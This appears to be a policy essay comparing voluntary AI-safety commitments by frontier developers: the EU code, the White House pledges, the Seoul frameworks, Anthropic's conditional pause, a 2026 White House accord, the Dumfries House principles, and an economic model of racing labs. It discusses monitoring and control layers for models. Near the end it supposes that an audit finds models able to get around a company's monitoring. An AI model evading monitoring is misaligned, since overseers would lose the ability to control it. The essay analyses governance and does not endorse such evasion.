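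Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright rules an overreach. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the ten-firm example, since xAI accepted the heaviest chapter and refused the two lighter ones. But the copyright chapter may burden a developer more than its short list of duties suggests. A company that promises to respect website owners' refusals could lose training data, and opponents in a lawsuit might cite its signature against it.

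Meta signed no part of the EU code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was on the August 2025 list of signatories either.

### What a company saves by not signing

Meta and xAI still have to obey the Act. Signatories get a recognised way to show compliance, and the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether they follow the code. A company outside the code has to explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. xAI is in this position for transparency and copyright.

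The code can also affect fines. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and must take commitments under the code into account when setting the amount. For a company with annual revenue of €200 billion, the maximum is €6 billion.

An example with invented figures shows how the law changes the decision to sign. Suppose that following the code costs a developer €100 million a year. If the developer refuses to sign, it spends €80 million meeting the Act's requirements and €15 million on lawyers and paperwork to prove it has met them, so refusing saves €5 million. If no law applied, refusing would save the whole €100 million. If the proof cost €30 million instead of €15 million, refusing would cost the developer €10 million more than signing.

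A company that doesn't sign therefore saves money mainly where the code goes beyond the Act, as Meta complained it does. This makes Meta a poor example of a free rider in Europe, because it must still comply with the Act even if it does less than the signatories.

The limit depends on enforcement. The duties began in August 2025, but under the Act the Commission could not fine these providers until August 2026, so a company that did very little in the first year ran a small risk. A developer can also avoid the Act by keeping a model out of Europe. Meta's licences for some of its Llama models that handle images, for example, withheld the usual rights from people and companies based in the EU. A developer that does this gives up a large market, a loss that no voluntary pledge could impose.

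### Which promises companies kept

In July 2023 seven American developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated media. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average company earned little more than half the points.

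The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 got zero. Cost doesn't explain the low scores well, even though strong protection is expensive, because the theft of a model hurts its owner first. The scores also depend on what companies disclose, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences in public. Some of those that scored zero probably have security measures they haven't disclosed.

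A low score doesn't always mean that a company broke its promises. The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any available in July 2023. A company that never built such a model could do nothing about most of the commitments and still keep its word. This may partly explain why the first seven companies scored better on average than those that joined later.

The promises from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul are easier to check. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company had to set out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below them. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. All 12 had made the Seoul commitments, so eight of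 the 20 had no published framework by METR's count.

Writing a framework costs a large company almost nothing, so a lack of money can't explain many of these failures. At least one happened because the company lost interest. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff two months before the summit, and Inflection was moving away from building the largest models. Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, however, kept training large models. Mistral has also signed the EU code's safety chapter, which requires a framework but lets a company give the full text to regulators without publishing it. A company may avoid publishing because outsiders could then hold it to its own limits.

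Developers that did publish could still miss their own deadlines. xAI released a draft in time for the Paris summit and said it would revise the draft within three months, but the revised version did not appear until August 2025.

Cost is a better explanation when keeping a promise takes computing power away from new models. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing several anonymous sources, that the team responsible never got close to that amount and that OpenAI had turned down its requests. By then the team had broken up. OpenAI needed the same chips to train and sell its models, so giving more to the team would have left fewer for that work.

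### Anthropic's pause becomes conditional

The Seoul companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic had similarly promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, to pause if a model's abilities went beyond what its safeguards could handle.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports.

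The condition makes restraint least likely when the race is closest. Suppose three developers are within two months of each other, and each has promised to pause only if it is six months ahead. None of them will pause, even if all three think a pause is needed and would accept one that applied to everyone. If one of them is a year ahead, the promise applies, but that developer can pause for several months and still lead.

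A promise to pause if the others did too would resemble a minimum participation rule, so a shared pause could begin once enough developers had signed. A condition about one company's lead can't produce a shared pause, because three close competitors can't all be six months ahead.

Anthropic's change was a downgrade, but probably not free-riding. A free rider would want its competitors to stop while it carried on, whereas Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for developers to coordinate their pace. Competitive pressure explains the change better, although a conditional pledge is also commercially convenient for a fast-growing company. Anthropic did at least make the change openly, rather than leaving the old pledge on its website and ignoring it.

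### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text, which sets out four layers of control for each company to adopt. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced the first ones on 3 December, and CNA lists them.

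| Layer | What each company promises | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
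| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes problems | Meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord has no legal force. Infosecurity Magazine notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Press accounts disagree about whether the December deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are but knows of no consequence for a company that misses one. A Semafor report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), describes the accord itself as nonbinding. The White House says companies "will aim to" have the board committees meet, which fairly clearly indicates that the deadlines are not binding.

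A signatory has a lot of freedom in how it meets the four demands. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and tell it to use an easy test. The accord also does not require the results to be public. Like Responsible Care's auditors after 2005, the auditors assess whether a company's controls work as the company intended, and nobody sets a level of risk that the controls must achieve.

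Some signatories were doing much of this before they signed. OpenAI, for instance, has had a board committee on safety since 2024 and has let outside groups test its models. Signing might require almost nothing new from such a company. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips and trains fewer models than the others, so it probably gave up little too.

Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg pitched the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it. This helps explain why Meta signed it despite refusing both the EU code and the planned standards authority, since a company that drafts a pledge can make sure it contains only terms the company can accept. Under the accord, every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is Meta's own position.

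Several executives came to the White House but did not sign. Hindustan Times names Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of chip maker AMD, and two executives from Palantir. Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* adds that Apple didn't attend.

Microsoft and Amazon might gain from the accord anyway. According to its text, it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures. If Congress waits because of the accord, every developer avoids the burden of a law, whether or not it signed, and nobody can withhold that benefit from Microsoft.

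But staying out spares a company so little that free-riding is an unlikely motive. Both companies had signed the whole EU code, which is more demanding and backed by law, and both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. They may have disliked the text, or their lawyers may have wanted more time. Basu reports that Amodei, who did sign, called the accord only "a start".

The milestones will give a first indication of which signatories are nominal. If a company names its auditor in January 2027 and describes what the auditor can see, outsiders can check what it has done. A bare announcement of compliance may mean only that the company hired an accounting firm to read its policies.

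### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026, the day after the White House announced its milestones, King Charles III hosted AI executives at Buckingham Palace for the launch of ten principles on AI. Discussions had started in September at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate linked to the king. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that promotes relations between Europe and the United States, coordinated the drafting.

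The principles cover many more subjects than the accord, including jobs, education, the environment and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) lists all ten. Two overlap with the accord: developers should rigorously test abilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm, and AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Another keeps humans responsible for decisions to kill, to sentence someone, or to deny them medical care or freedom, a subject the accord doesn't mention.

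The ten principles require much less in practice. They don't call for an auditor or a board committee, they set no date, and the document says it doesn't aim to prescribe a regulatory system. A company could agree to all ten without hiring anyone. It would also be hard to show that the company had broken one, since people disagree about what counts as a fair share of AI's benefits.

It isn't certain that companies signed anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI as signatories. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* says that companies "agreed" the principles. A Reuters report in French, Boursorama's *Le roi Charles dévoile des principes d'IA "centrés sur l'humain"*, says only that the companies helped to develop them. A company that later ignores the principles could say it had only taken part in a discussion.

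The table shows which of the five arrangements the largest developers accepted. The EU code column is based on the Commission's August 2025 list, and the last column is based on LaCasse.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code | White House accord 2026 | Dumfries House 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | All | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | All | Yes | Yes |
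| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | All | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | All | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | All | No | Not named |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | Not named |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter | Yes | Not named |

The burden of a commitment does not seem to be the only thing that decided what companies signed. Amazon and Microsoft accepted the EU code, but Amazon seems to have accepted neither of the two lighter documents of 2026, and Microsoft only the less demanding of the two. Meta and xAI signed the American accord but do not appear among the companies at Dumfries House, where signing would have committed them to less. They may not have been invited. Politics probably matters too, since for an American company a refusal at the White House is more noticeable than an absence from a British palace.

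Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the only three companies that accepted all five, and they are also the founders of the planned standards authority. This suggests that the same few companies are willing to take on new commitments each time while the others choose which ones to accept, though it doesn't prove that these three do the most safety work.

### Why a new model expects the race to continue

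None of the five arrangements limits how fast a developer may go. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that this omission matters more than anything the White House accord contains. The paper models companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe.

Each laboratory in the model spends 5% of its computing power on safety, chooses how much to spend on making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. The race runs through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win a prize worth three times what each laboratory is worth without it. A year's lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. But a catastrophe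 caused by any laboratory destroys the value of all of them.

Going slower gives safety research more time to catch up. Gan calls the resulting cut in accumulated risk the "value of a month", and a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this value is above a certain hurdle. If one rule applied to everybody, the hurdle would be the cost of waiting for future profits, which the model sets at 0.25% a month. For *N* laboratories that choose separately, it is

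*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

where *r* is the 0.25% cost of waiting, *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first part is larger than 0.25% because a laboratory counts only its own share of the risk it creates, a third when there are three. The second part is the gain from taking the prize away from rivals. With three laboratories, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5, the formula gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Racing laboratories therefore refuse many delays that would benefit them all.

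| Three laboratories | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chooses for itself | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan's formula for a laboratory's expected payoff shows that this is a free-rider problem. In the table below, a surviving laboratory is worth 1 without the prize. When all three race, for example, each has a 25% chance of survival and, if it survives, expects a third of a prize worth 3. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.50, or 0.48 after a deduction for waiting.

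| Outcome | Expected value for each slow laboratory | Expected value for each fast laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | – | 0.48 |
| One slows to 0.06%; the others choose freely | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| Two keep to 0.06%; one races at 50% | 0.54 | 2.24 |
| All three keep to 0.06% | 1.59 | – |

A laboratory that slows down alone loses, because its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%, while its rivals' expected value more than doubles. Its restraint reduces the danger from 75% to 57%, but the rivals get most of the benefit. If all three slow down together, each is far better off than in a race, but any one could then gain by breaking the agreement. Gan concludes that a voluntary promise about speed would not last. The model also gives Anthropic a reason to make its pause conditional, though a condition based on its lead does nothing to bring about the outcome in the last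 row.

The accord limits neither research nor speed, so signing it does not change what a laboratory gains by going faster. In the model, its audits can affect only safety work. If they led every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the laboratories would respond by devoting all the rest to capability research. The probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%, a large improvement, but the accord doesn't require companies to devote any particular amount to safety.

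The figures are less reliable than the reasoning. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. He also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and sets *κ* so that the model produces that share. The model therefore can't be evidence that real companies race this fast. When Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and competition for the prize explains less of the difference.

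The model also leaves out the money that laboratories earn from customers along the way. A real company might keep more computing power for paying customers, which would slow its research, or it might speed its research up because customers leave for a better AI model. No government has proposed a rule that limits capability research to 0.06% of computing power. Such a rule would nearly stop that research for almost six years.

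Gan finds one other way to slow the race, which is for every laboratory to publish its capability findings immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead by rushing. He admits that real companies publish late and keep some results private, and that foreign competitors would read the findings too.

The prediction about the accord follows almost directly from the assumption that audits affect only safety work. In practice, an audit might also delay training. If an auditor found that a company's models could get around its monitoring, the board committee might hold back the next training run until engineers fixed the problem. Under the accord, companies are supposed to resolve such issues promptly, but they can keep training in the meantime.
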